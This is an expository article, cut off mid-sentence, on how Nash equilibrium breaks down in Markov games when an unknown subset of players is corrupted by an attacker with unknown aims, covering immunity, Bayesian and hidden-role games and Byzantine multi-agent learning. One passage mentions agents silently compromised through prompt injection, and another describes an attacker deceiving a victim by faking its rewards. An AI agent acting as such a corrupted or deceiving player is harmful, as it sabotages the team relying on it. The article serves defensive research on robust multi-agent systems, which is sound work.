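# Why Nash equilibrium fails when the corrupted players and the attacker's objective are unknown

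## Markov games and what a Nash equilibrium needs to know

A Markov game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who act at the same time, at each step, in an environment that changes with their actions. Game theorists usually call it a stochastic game. Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille call it the first general dynamic model of a game in *Stochastic games* (2015). Computer scientists later made it the standard setting for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Robot swarms and vehicle fleets are the usual examples.

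The usual notion of a solution is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* that every finite game has at least one. The idea extends easily to Markov games as long as everyone knows who is playing and what each player wants. It becomes hard to apply when an attacker may have taken over some of the players, and the others know neither which ones nor what the attacker wants from them.

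### The parts of a Markov game

A Markov game with a finite horizon consists of:

- a list of players, numbered 1 to $n$;
- a set of states, where a state $s$ records everything about the present situation that matters for what comes next;
- for each player $i$, a set of actions $A_i$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of moving to state $s'$ when the players in state $s$ jointly take the actions $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$;
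- for each player $i$, a reward function $r_i(s, a)$;
- a horizon $H$, the number of steps.

The lecture slides *Multiagent Learning I* use the example of keepaway, a football drill in which "keepers" pass a ball among themselves while "takers" try to win it. The state is the position and orientation of every player, plus the position of the ball. The actions include going to the ball and passing to a particular teammate. Their outcomes are partly random, since a pass may run wide. Suppose the rewards are one point to each keeper and minus one to each taker for every second the keepers hold the ball, and the horizon is ten minutes, after which the coach stops the drill.

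A policy $\pi_i$ is a rule that gives player $i$'s action probabilities in each state. (Some policies look at the whole history of play. A policy that looks only at the current state and the step number is a Markov policy.) Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except $i$. Player $i$'s value is then its expected total reward:

$$V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_i(s_h, a_h)\right]$$

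Many authors instead let the game run forever and multiply rewards $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so that the sum stays finite. Either way, each player has one value, which depends on every player's policy.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a case small enough to do by hand. Two players, Row and Column, alternate between two states whatever they do, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Column's reward is always the negative of Row's. In state 0 they play matching pennies: each shows heads or tails, and Row wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In state 1 Row's rewards are these:

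| | Column's first action | Column's second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row's first action | 0 | 3 |
| Row's second action | 2 | −1 |

Suppose Row plays its first action with probability 0.8 in both states, and Column plays its first action with probability 0.25. Row's expected payoff is then −0.3 per visit to state 0 and 1.75 per visit to state 1. So $V(0) = -0.3 + 0.9\,V(1)$ and $V(1) = 1.75 + 0.9\,V(0)$, and Row's value starting from state 0 is 6.71.

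### The Nash condition

A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$,

$$V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})$$

At a Nash equilibrium, no player $i$ can increase its expected total reward by changing its own policy while the other players' policies stay fixed.

The policies in the example are not a Nash equilibrium, because each player can gain by changing its own policy. If Column's policy stays fixed, Row does best by playing its second action in state 0 and its first in state 1, which raises its value from 6.71 to 13.29. If Row's policy stays fixed, Column does best with the same pattern, which lowers Row's value to −1.26. In the equilibrium that Garrido-Merchán computes, Row plays both actions with equal probability in every state. Column does the same in state 0 but plays its first action with probability two-thirds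 in state 1. Row's value from state 0 is then 4.74.

The Nash condition covers only players who deviate alone. Garrido-Merchán also gives a one-shot game in which two teammates share a payoff of 10 if both choose their first action, 6 if both choose their second, and 4 if both choose their third. They get 0 if only one chooses the third. Both choosing the third action is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone reduces the payoff from 4 to 0. To get 10, they would have to switch together. An attacker who controls two players can make this kind of joint move, which the condition does not cover.

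The inequality above has a second gap, for which game theorists have a standard repair. It measures value from the start of play, so it doesn't constrain what players would do in situations that never come up. Suppose a keeper's policy is to kick the ball off the pitch whenever a certain teammate dribbles instead of passing. If the teammate therefore never dribbles, the keeper never has to carry out the threat, and the condition can hold. Yet if the teammate did dribble, carrying out the threat would hurt the keeper as well.

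A Markov perfect equilibrium rules this out. It consists of Markov policies that satisfy the inequality from every state and at every step, including states that play never reaches. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, write this condition as $V_i^{\pi}(s) \ge V_i^{\pi_i', \pi_{-i}}(s)$ for all $s$, all $i$ and all $\pi_i'$. Equivalently, the policies must form an equilibrium in every state's "stage game", a one-shot game whose payoffs are the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023) considers only these equilibria, arguing that the others depend on players coordinating and committing themselves in stage games off the path of play, which is unrealistic for learning agents.

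With finitely many players, states, actions and steps, such an equilibrium always exists, and one can build it backwards from the last step. No later steps remain at that point, so each state is a one-shot game, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. The players may have to randomise, as in matching pennies, where a player can exploit an opponent who always picks the same side of the coin. Adding each player's expected value from that equilibrium to the rewards of the previous step makes each state there a one-shot game too, and the same procedure repeats back to step 1.

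Games without a last step need a different argument. Deng and colleagues define a map that takes any set of policies and adjusts each one, in each state, towards the actions that would improve on it:

$$f(\pi)_i(s,a) = \frac{\pi_i(s,a) + \max(0,\, Q_i(s,a) - V_i(s))}{1 + \sum_b \max(0,\, Q_i(s,b) - V_i(s))}$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is what player $i$ gets by playing $a$ once in state $s$ and then going back to its policy. The map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem there is some set of policies that it leaves unchanged. At that point no player has an improving action anywhere, which makes it a Markov perfect equilibrium. (Finding the equilibrium is another matter. Deng and colleagues prove that even approximating one is as hard as approximating a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, a problem for which nobody expects a fast general algorithm.)

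### What the condition takes for granted

Nash's paper assumes a given number of players and a definite payoff to each of them for every combination of strategies. Markov games keep both assumptions, which are easy to overlook there because they are written as subscripts.

The condition must hold for "every player $i$", so checking it requires a list of the players, each a separate decision-maker. It also requires each player's reward function, because the condition compares values and $V_i$ is a sum of $r_i$. Without $r_3$, for example, nobody can check player 3's inequality or compute the $Q_3$ in the map above. The condition also assumes that player $i$ chooses its own policy, because the alternatives $\pi_i'$ are policies that player $i$ might adopt for its own benefit.

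Garrido-Merchán states that once the other players' policies are fixed and depend only on the state, player $i$ faces a Markov decision process, the one-player version of a Markov game, and solving it gives the best response. Player $i$ can therefore find a best response without knowing the others' rewards, but only if it knows their policies. Before play starts, the usual way to predict those policies is to reason about what the other players want.

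### The attack

*Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can arbitrarily corrupt any subset of up to $k$ out of $n$ players at deployment, after they have trained and settled on their policies. The designer knows $k$ but not the subset. The attacker chooses the corrupted players' actions, while the honest players keep pursuing their own stated payoffs.

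In the keepaway drill, the corrupted player is a keeper who has taken a bribe. The briber may want the ball lost quickly, may have bet that the drill will last at least five minutes, or may want one particular teammate to look clumsy. The other keepers may see the same first pass in each case.

Researchers often call such players "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for a component that keeps running and seems to work but does the wrong thing. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) give each agent a hidden label at the start of an episode, 0 for cooperative and 1 for adversarial. Whenever an agent labelled 1 picks an action, the attacker's action replaces it. The labels stay fixed until the episode ends, and the other agents must rely on their own partial observations. In their main setting, the attacker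 controls one agent per episode.

More is hidden from the learner in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026). A central controller announces a joint action for the team, and an unknown set of agents, the same in every episode, may overwrite their own parts of it before execution. The controller sees its planned action, the reward and the next state, but not the overwrite or the action the team carried out. The paper's main model also gives the attacker a timing advantage, because the corrupted agents see the current plan before they act, whereas in Li and colleagues' model honest and adversarial agents move simultaneously.

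Both papers judge the honest side by how it fares against the most harmful attacker, which amounts to giving the attacker a payoff exactly opposite to the team's. This is a modelling choice, and the actual threats are broader. Li and colleagues also consider random actions after a hardware or software fault, and a broken motor has no payoff. *VISER* (2023), which studies games between a "victim" and an "exploiter", gives the exploiter its own reward function, so the exploiter harms the victim only when doing so increases its reward.

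Several similar problems leave the list of players and their motives intact. In a robust Markov game, the uncertainty is about the environment. Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, let the transition probabilities vary within a set distance of a nominal model, and each player maximises its value under the worst case in that range. *Robust multi agent reinforcement learning with model uncertainty* also allows uncertainty about the rewards, and models the uncertainty as the choice of an imaginary extra player, "nature", who works against everyone. The real players remain honest in both papers, so a Nash-style equilibrium can still be defined as one in which no player can improve its own worst case by changing policy alone. The distinction between an uncertain environment and corrupted players is less sharp for a team under one controller, where Sun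 and Wang show that a hidden attack can be rewritten exactly as uncertainty about the environment, although the range of that uncertainty then depends on which agents the attacker controls.

False information is a different threat. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) consider teams whose members send each other messages, some of them malicious, and defend the team by reconstructing the messages. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) considers an adversary that distorts what the agents observe about the state, and finds that a robust Nash equilibrium does not always exist in that setting. An agent fooled in either way still pursues its original goal, and better information would fix its behaviour. Sun and Wang point out that filtering does not help against a corrupted player, because the damage comes from the player's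 action, which has already changed the shared state. For example, a bribed keeper can still kick the ball to a taker even if the other keepers ignore everything he shouts.

A maximin policy, also called a security strategy, can be found without assuming what the opponent wants. It is a policy whose lowest value over everything the other players might do is as high as possible. In the two-state example, Row's original policy earned 6.71 against one careless opponent but guaranteed only −1.26. The maximin policy, which plays every action with equal probability in each state, guarantees 4.74. This is also the equilibrium value, because the game has two players with exactly opposite rewards and, as *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) notes, the minimax theorem makes the two values equal in such games. With other payoffs, they can differ. The equilibrium then depends on Column's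 rewards, while Row's maximin policy depends only on Row's own rewards, the transition probabilities and the moves available to Column.

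## What goes wrong when the corrupted players or their aim are unknown

A game with three players and a single step is enough to show the problem. Each player picks S (safe) or R (risky) without seeing what the others pick. All three then receive the same payoff, which depends only on how many of them picked R:

| Number of players who pick R | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 |
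| 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 6 |

Three robots deciding whether to lift a heavy crate would face something like this. If all three lift, they deliver the crate. If only two lift, they drop it. If only one lifts, it can't move the crate and wastes some battery, so the outcome is slightly worse than if nobody had tried.

### Two equilibria

Write RRR for the case where all three pick R. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to S alone leaves two Rs and cuts its own payoff from 10 to 0. SSS is also a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to R alone cuts its own payoff from 6 to 5. No other combination of definite choices qualifies. With two Rs, the player who picked S could raise its payoff from 0 to 10 by switching. With one R, the player who picked it could go from 5 to 6. (If the players randomise, there is one more equilibrium, in which each picks R with probability about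 0.52. It pays about 3.9 on average, which is worse than either of the others.)

RRR and SSS both satisfy the Nash condition, which doesn't rank one above the other. A designer who writes the policies of all three robots and trusts all three would choose RRR, since 10 is more than 6.

If an attacker takes over player 3 after the designer has chosen RRR, it can make player 3 pick S, and the other two players drop from 10 to 0. If the designer has chosen SSS, the worst the attacker can do is make player 3 pick R, and the others drop from 6 to 5. SSS therefore yields 4 points less than RRR when nobody is corrupted, but 5 points more in the worst case when one player is.

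The payoff is shared, so when one player deviates from RRR, every player loses 10 points, compared with only 1 when a player deviates from SSS. The larger loss makes RRR look like the more stable equilibrium because it gives an honest player more reason not to deviate. But it doesn't deter an attacker who doesn't care about the shared payoff, and the other players still lose 10 points if the attacker deviates.

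### A deviator's gain and everyone else's loss

The Nash condition limits what a player can gain by deviating, but not what the other players can lose. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, defines a separate condition for each. An equilibrium is *k-resilient* if coalitions of up to $k$ players cannot gain by deviating together, an idea that goes back to Robert Aumann in 1959. It is *t-immune* if the players who stick to it are no worse off when up to $t$ others deviate, a condition that Halpern and his co-authors introduced in 2006.

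The difference is easy to see in symbols. Write $u_i(\sigma)$ for player $i$'s payoff when everyone follows the profile $\sigma$. In this notation, the Nash condition is $u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) \le u_i(\sigma)$ for every player $i$ and every alternative $\sigma_i'$. Immunity requires

$$u_j(\tau_T, \sigma_{-T}) \ge u_j(\sigma)$$

for every set $T$ of at most $t$ players, every way $\tau_T$ in which they might deviate, and every player $j$ outside $T$. In the Nash inequality, the player who deviates is also the player whose payoff counts. In the immunity inequality, they are different players.

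Halpern's own example is a group of $n$ people at a bargaining table. If all of them stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Everyone staying is $k$-resilient for every $k$, because 2 is the highest payoff available and no coalition can improve on it. But one person walking out leaves all who remain with nothing. RRR works the same way: no coalition of any size can gain by leaving it, and a single deviation ruins it. (SSS isn't 1-immune either, strictly speaking, since the others lose a point. Immunity is all-or-nothing and doesn't distinguish a loss of 1 from a loss of 10.)

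Most of the well-known refinements of Nash equilibrium fail to rule out such cases, as an example in *Beyond Dominance and Nash* (Kalai and Kalai, 2023) shows. A producer decides whether to make hard or soft chips, and prefers hard. Each of many users chooses which type to plan for, and wants only to match the producer. Everyone choosing hard is the only Nash equilibrium, and it also satisfies five standard refinements (strong, perfect, proper, coalition-proof and stochastically stable). But if something outside the model makes the producer switch to soft, every user is stuck with the wrong choice, and their payoff falls from 1 to −1.

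Penalties don't help either. Suppose the designer of the three-player game deducts 6 points from any player who picks S. R is then each player's best choice whatever the others do, so RRR is an equilibrium in dominant strategies, and no player needs to predict what the others will do. But an attacker who doesn't care about the fine still makes player 3 pick S, and players 1 and 2 still drop from 10 to 0. *When Selfish Meets Evil* says that *Byzantine* players "do not respond to any rules or (financial) incentives". The fine does harm here because it removes SSS, the equilibrium at which the attacker could do little.

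How much one deviation matters depends on the game. Gradwohl and Reingold (2014), in *Fault tolerance in large games*, agree that Nash equilibrium offers no general guarantee against irrational or colluding players, but they show that two classes of games with many players tolerate both to a measurable degree. These results help little with a small team in which any one robot can drop the crate.

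### Taking the information away one piece at a time

So far, the attacker has only exposed a weakness in one equilibrium. The definition of Nash equilibrium still works as long as everyone knows which players the attacker controls and what it wants.

Say that everyone knows it controls player 3. Players 1 and 2 then care about this table, which shows their payoff:

| Players 1 and 2 | Player 3 picks S | Player 3 picks R |
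|---|---|---|
| Both pick S | 6 | 5 |
| One picks S, one picks R | 5 | 0 |
| Both pick R | 0 | 10 |

When the corrupted player and the attacker's aim are both known, the attacker's payoff can replace that player's original payoff, which gives an ordinary three-player game. Suppose the attacker earns a point whenever player 3 picks S, and cares about nothing else. Player 3 then always picks S, which puts players 1 and 2 in the left-hand column. There, each does better with S whatever the other does, so SSS is the only equilibrium and players 1 and 2 get 6. If the attacker instead earns a point whenever player 3 picks R, the right-hand column applies. It is then an equilibrium for players 1 and 2 both to pick R, which gives them 10, and also for both to pick S, which gives them 5.

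If an attacker controls two players, it chooses both of their actions, so the model should also replace them with a single player whose actions are pairs, one action for each original player. Nash's theorem then applies as usual.

Suppose players 1 and 2 know which player is corrupted but not what the attacker wants. They have the same table as before but don't know which column they are in. If they expect player 3 to pick S, their best reply is SS, which earns 6. If they expect R, their best reply is RR, which earns 10 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong. Their own payoffs in the table are the same whichever aim the attacker has, so they can't use those payoffs to work out which equilibrium to play.

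The range of possible aims is wide, which makes it hard to rule any out in advance. Sun and Wang mention agents that malfunction, agents silently compromised through prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads), and agents that deliberately depart from the plan. There is no reason to expect these agents to deviate in the same way. Even ordinary users can have aims that the modeller didn't expect. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011) point to the file-sharing network Gnutella, where sharing seemed to burden users without benefiting them. Nearly 70 percent of users shared no files, as the standard payoffs predict, but others shared so much that the top 1 percent of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses, perhaps because they enjoyed it. The paper suggests that other people may sabotage such a service out of concern for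 copyright or purely for pleasure.

The aim may also concern something the game doesn't list among its outcomes. In *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, Eliaz (2002) describes an Israeli election in which, on his reading, Arab citizens preferred Barak to Sharon but stayed home to punish Barak. A ranking of the two candidates can't represent the wish to punish one of them.

A wrong guess can lead to a very large loss. In an example from *VISER*, a victim can take a cautious action that yields at least $x$, where $x$ can be arbitrarily large, or a bold one that yields $3x$ or nothing, depending on what the opponent does. If the victim is wrong about which action the opponent prefers, it takes the bold action and gets nothing.

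The attacker can also cause the wrong guess by spreading false information about its own rewards, an attack that *Inception* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies. In the paper's example, the victim chooses "up" or "down" and the attacker chooses "left" or "right". The victim gets 1 for answering left with down or right with up, and 0 otherwise. The attacker gets 5 if the outcome is up and left, and 0 otherwise. A victim who knows this expects left and plays down, so the attacker gets nothing. The attacker therefore pretends to prefer right. The victim computes the equilibrium of that fictitious game and plays up. The attacker then plays left and gets 5, while the victim gets 0 instead of 1. The attack works because the victim computes the equilibrium correctly, which lets the attacker predict how the victim will respond to the false information.

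**The set of corrupted players unknown.** Each possible set of corrupted players gives a different game, because the set determines whose payoffs to replace and who can move jointly. If the attacker controls at most $k$ of $n$ players, the number of possible sets is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}$$

The three-player game with $k = 1$ has four possible corrupted sets: nobody, player 1, player 2 or player 3. With $n = 10$ and $k = 2$ there are $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$, including the empty set. With $n = 100$ and $k = 5$ there are about 79 million. These counts assume that the attacker's aim is known. If each nonempty set could go with either of two aims, the ten-player case has 111 candidate games instead of 56.

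Suppose any attacker in the three-player game would want S. If nobody is corrupted, RRR is an equilibrium and player 1 might earn 10 by playing R. If the attacker controls player 2 or player 3, SSS is the only equilibrium and player 1 should pick S. Player 1 has to choose without knowing which game it is in.

Honest players face different lists of possible corrupted sets. In Eliaz's model, a non-faulty player knows that it is not faulty, but doesn't know which other players are faulty or how many there are. In the ten-player case, such a player can rule out the ten sets that contain it, which leaves 46. Every other honest player rules out a different ten. They may also disagree about which of the remaining sets are likely, as Eliaz notes, and so choose different actions.

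In a Markov game with many steps, the problem also affects earlier steps, because the payoffs at each step include the value of the states that follow. Suppose the three-player game is a state at the last step and the honest players would pick R in it. Its value to them is 10 if nobody is corrupted, and 0 if the attacker controls one player and wants S. We can't calculate the payoffs at any earlier step until we choose which value to use.

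### Letting chance pick the corrupted players

A game theorist could reply that Nash equilibrium still applies if the description of the game is expanded to include the unknown facts. Harsanyi showed in the 1960s how to do this for players who don't know each other's payoffs. In an added opening move, chance picks the unknown facts, and each player is told only its own part of the result. The 56 games then become branches of one large game, called a Bayesian game, which has an equilibrium.

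This is correct, but choosing the opening move requires probabilities. In the three-player game, let $p$ be the probability an honest player assigns to the attacker controlling one of the other two, and suppose again that the attacker always picks S. If all the honest players pick R, their expected payoff is $10(1-p)$. If they all pick S, it is 6. So R is the better plan when $p$ is below 0.4, and S is better when $p$ is above 0.4.

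(Between 0.4 and two-thirds, R is the worse plan but still an equilibrium. A player who switches to S alone gets 5 if someone is corrupted and 0 if nobody is, so switching pays only when $5p$ exceeds $10(1-p)$.)

The players also need to share these beliefs, or at least know one another's. Suppose nobody is corrupted, but players 1 and 3 put $p$ at 0.1 and player 2 puts it at 0.8. Players 1 and 3 expect the others to think as they do, so they pick R. Player 2 picks S because, even if it expects every honest player to pick R, its expected payoff is 4 from S and 2 from R. Only two players pick R, so all three get 0.

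Whether anyone can supply the probabilities depends on the threat. An engineer may know how often a motor fails. In the Byzantine agreement problem, soldiers must reach a common decision although some may be traitors. Halpern thinks it reasonable in many applications to assume a probability distribution over the preferences of the "general", an assumption he says is standard in game theory but less so in distributed computing. It is much harder to say how often a new kind of attacker will want one thing rather than another. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* allows for a continuum of possible attack objectives, so the prior must cover infinitely many aims. Eliaz avoids probabilities altogether, as do Sun and Wang.

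None of this refutes Nash's existence theorem, which applies to finite games with a payoff for every player in every outcome. Each of the 56 candidates is such a game once the attacker's aim is specified. The combined game with finitely many possible aims is one too, once the probabilities are specified. Until then, the model is incomplete, so it isn't a counterexample to the theorem. Halpern similarly traces the difficulty to Nash equilibrium's assumption that the game's structure, including all the players and all their possible moves, is common knowledge.

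### The exception: two players with opposite payoffs

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player can compute its equilibrium strategy from its own payoffs alone. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that a pair of strategies in such a game is a Nash equilibrium if and only if each player's strategy maximises its own worst-case payoff. A player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, and a computer can find an equilibrium in polynomial time.

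The same holds in zero-sum Markov games, even for a player who never sees what the opponent does. In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020), the learner observes only the state and its own return. Its minimax policy $\mu^*$ still satisfies

$$V^{\mu^*, \nu} \ge V^*$$

for every opponent policy $\nu$, where $V^*$ is the value of the game.

The three-player game has a version of this. Suppose the attacker controls player 3 and wants to make the shared payoff as low as possible. Let players 1 and 2 act as one, with a shared random device that the attacker can't see. Their best worst case is to play SS with probability 10/11 and RR with probability 1/11. The expected payoff is then the same whichever action player 3 takes:

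$$\tfrac{10}{11}\cdot 6 + \tfrac{1}{11}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{10}{11}\cdot 5 + \tfrac{1}{11}\cdot 10 = \tfrac{60}{11} \approx 5.45$$

This is also the pair's equilibrium strategy, and it follows from the pair's payoffs alone.

The two-player zero-sum game is an exception because its definition fixes both the attacker's objective and the attacker's identity. Zero-sum means that the attacker wants the opposite of what the pair wants, and with two players, there is only one possible opponent. The exception fails when either the objective or the identity is unknown.

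The pair's best reply depends on the attacker's aim. If the attacker only wants player 3 to pick R, the best reply is RR, which earns 10. If it only wants player 3 to pick S, the best reply is SS, which earns 6. The mixture above still earns 5.45 in both cases, so its guarantee holds, but it is no longer an equilibrium strategy because it is not a best reply to what the attacker does.

We learn almost nothing from knowing that a game is zero-sum if it has more than two players. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives a simple reason: any game becomes zero-sum if one adds a dummy player who takes no actions and whose payoff is minus the sum of the others' payoffs. Suppose the original three-player game gets a fourth player who receives −30 when the others get 10 each, −18 when they get 6 each, and so on. The payoffs now sum to zero, but RRR and SSS are still equilibria with different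 values, and combining one player's part of RRR with the others' parts of SSS still does not give an equilibrium.

Adding structure to the game only partly restores the result. In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, Cai, Candogan and colleagues study zero-sum games in which every player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games. Linear programming can still find an equilibrium efficiently. But different equilibria can have different payoffs, strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together, and an equilibrium strategy need not maximise its player's worst-case payoff.

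The crate-lifting robots have the same problem if players 1 and 2 lose their shared random device and must choose independently. Player 3 is still hostile and wants the shared payoff to be as low as possible. In one equilibrium, players 1 and 2 pick S while player 3 picks R, which gives the pair 5. In another, all three pick R with probability about 0.52, which gives the pair about 3.9. A player who computed the second equilibrium and played its part would be following Nash but would have a worse guarantee than the pair could have had by picking S.

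Finally, suppose player 1 doesn't know which of the other two players is corrupted. It can still compute a maximin strategy from its own payoffs by treating both as opponents. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests when the world* (2026) describes the other players in the general $n$-player version of this calculation as a single adversarial coalition. Player 1's maximin strategy is to pick R with probability one-third, which guarantees an expected payoff of 3.33 whatever players 2 and 3 do. But at most one of them is corrupted, and if every honest player picks S, each is guaranteed at least 5. To count on that 5, player 1 has to predict that the other honest player, whichever one it is, will also pick S.

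## Putting probabilities on who is corrupted and what they want

Game theorists can take a Bayesian approach to an attack by giving each combination of corrupted players and attacker's aim a probability, then revising the probabilities as evidence arrives. An honest player maximises its average payoff over these combinations, weighted by their probabilities, so game theorists can apply the Nash condition without knowing which combination is the true one.

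### Two advisers

Suppose a client has a decision to make and two advisers, exactly one of whom is corrupted. Following the honest adviser pays 10, following the corrupted one pays 0, and ignoring both pays 6. If $p$ is the probability that adviser 1 is the corrupted one, the client's expected payoffs are:

| Choice | Expected payoff | With $p = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Follow adviser 1 | $10(1-p)$ | 8 |
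| Follow adviser 2 | $10p$ | 2 |
| Ignore both | 6 | 6 |

The client should follow adviser 1 if $p$ is below 0.4, follow adviser 2 if $p$ is above 0.6, and otherwise ignore both. With $p = 0.2$, following adviser 1 earns 8 on average, whereas a client who looked only at the worst case would settle for 6. The client doesn't need to know $p$ precisely, since any value below 0.4 leads to the same choice. But 8 is only an average, and the client gets 0 if adviser 1 is corrupted.

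Now suppose the client consults the advisers for $H$ rounds and sees the payoff after each. It can follow adviser 1 until the advice fails, then follow adviser 2 for the rest. The client then has at most one bad round, so it is guaranteed at least $10(H-1)$ even if $p$ was badly wrong. This holds even if the corrupted adviser gives good advice for a while to gain trust, because its first bad recommendation exposes it. Ignoring both advisers yields $6H$, which is more than the guarantee over two rounds (12 against 10) but less over three (18 against 20) or more.

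The chance to learn can also make a risk worth taking. With $p = 0.5$ and a single round, the client should ignore both advisers, because following either earns only 5 on average. With two rounds, it should try one of them. Half the time it picks the honest adviser and earns 20, and otherwise it earns at least 10, so it averages at least 15, compared with 12 for ignoring both.

### Harsanyi's lottery

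The client only has to form beliefs about its advisers. When several honest players have to coordinate, each also needs beliefs about what the others believe. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, describes the resulting regress for two players who don't know each other's payoffs. Player 1's choice depends on what it thinks player 2 wants, on what it thinks player 2 thinks player 1 wants, and so on without end. In a game with $n$ players, each player has $n-1$ expectations of the first kind and $(n-1)^2$ of the second, or 9 and 81 when there are ten players.

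Harsanyi replaces the whole sequence with a single opening chance move, which draws a *type* for each player from a joint probability distribution that everyone knows, now usually called the common prior. A type covers everything private about a player, including what the player knows about the others. In Harsanyi's example of two firms competing on price, chance draws each firm's costs and finances, and how much each firm finds out about its rival's. Each player sees only its own type $\theta_i$ and computes the conditional probabilities $p(\theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i)$ of the other players' types.

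A strategy $\sigma_i$ now gives an action for each type that player $i$ might have. The strategies form a Bayesian equilibrium if, for every player $i$, every type $\theta_i$ and every alternative action $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}} p(\theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i)\, u_i(\sigma(\theta), \theta) \;\ge\; \sum_{\theta_{-i}} p(\theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i)\, u_i(a_i', \sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i}), \theta)$$

This is the Nash condition with average payoffs in place of payoffs. The players know all the rules of the enlarged game, and the only thing they don't know is the result of a chance move, much as card players don't know each other's hands.

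The three crate-lifting robots show what the common prior contributes. Suppose everyone knows that nobody is corrupted with probability 0.7, and that each robot is the only corrupted one with probability 0.1. From robot 1's point of view, there are three moments at which to assess the danger:

- *Ex ante*, before robot 1 learns its own type, the probability that one of the other two is corrupted is 0.2.
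- *Ex interim*, once it knows that it is honest, the probability is $0.2/0.9$, or about 0.22.
- *Ex post*, after all the types have come out, the probability is either 0 or 1. (An ex post equilibrium is one that no player would want to leave even then.)

If a corrupted robot always picks S, the honest robots do better with R as long as the ex interim probability is below 0.4. They all calculate this probability the same way and get 0.22, so each can pick R and expect the others to do the same. This avoids the earlier failure, in which the players' beliefs differed.

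### Hidden identities, known aims

In some party games, the lottery actually takes place. At the start of Mafia, a few players are randomly chosen to be mafiosi, and the rest are villagers. The mafiosi know one another, but each villager knows only their own role. At night the mafiosi secretly eliminate a villager, and by day everyone votes on whom to eliminate next. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which an uninformed majority plays against a hidden minority with exactly opposite payoffs. The majority knows what the minority wants but not who belongs to it. The paper's other examples include computer networks with compromised nodes, and a chess experiment in which a player chooses between the suggestions of two advisers, one of whom wants the player to lose.

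Carminati and colleagues analyse such a game by splitting each player $i$ into an honest half $i^+$ and a hostile half $i^-$. Chance decides which half acts. The other players see what $i$ does, but not which half acted. If one attacker coordinates all the hostile players, as in a compromised network, a single adversary replaces all the hostile halves. The game then has $n+1$ players, each either always honest or always hostile.

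The proposed solution, a hidden-role equilibrium, is a joint strategy $x$ for the honest halves that solves

$$\max_{x} \; \min_{y} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{roles}}\left[u(x, y)\right]$$

where $y$ is the hostile side's strategy and $u$ is the honest team's payoff. The formula averages over who is hostile, but takes the worst case over what the hostile players do.

Carminati and colleagues reject plain Nash equilibrium because it doesn't capture team coordination. In the crate game, for example, it allows SSS even when all three robots are honest. They also reject letting each team agree on a shared random plan before the game, since nobody knows yet who is on which team.

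The order of the max and the min matters too. The hostile players know the honest side's strategy and reply to it. If the hostile players had to commit first, the honest players could agree on a passphrase that no hostile player knew, exchange it in the first round, and so identify everyone.

A trusted mediator makes the problem much easier. Honest players report everything they know to the mediator, which recommends an action to every player, and the honest ones follow it. A hostile player can lie, but only by sending a report that an honest player could have sent, because any other report would expose it. This reduces the problem to a two-player zero-sum game between the mediator and the attacker, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Without a mediator, the players can simulate one with cryptographic protocols if more than half of them are honest and they can talk in private.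 For a fixed number of players and a coordinated attacker, this gives an efficient algorithm. In most other cases, Carminati and colleagues show that the problem is at least NP-hard or coNP-hard, so they expect no fast general method. They did compute exact equilibria for five- and six-player versions of Avalon, a relative of Mafia.

In these games, a random deal justifies the probabilities and the rules define the hostile side's aim. A network operator can't rely on either, because an intruder chooses which nodes to compromise and may have some purpose other than making the network fail.

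### Corruption as a type

Li and colleagues apply Harsanyi's lottery to Markov games in which all honest agents share one reward function and each sees only part of the state. An agent's type is the hidden label described earlier, 0 for cooperative and 1 for adversarial. With $N$ agents and at most one corrupted, there are $N+1$ possible label vectors $\theta$.

At the start of an episode, chance draws $\theta$ from a prior $p(\theta)$. At each step, every agent $i$ uses its history $H^i$ (its past observations and actions) to choose an intended action $a^i$. The attacker's policy $\hat\pi$ then determines the executed actions $\bar a$ of the agents labelled 1:

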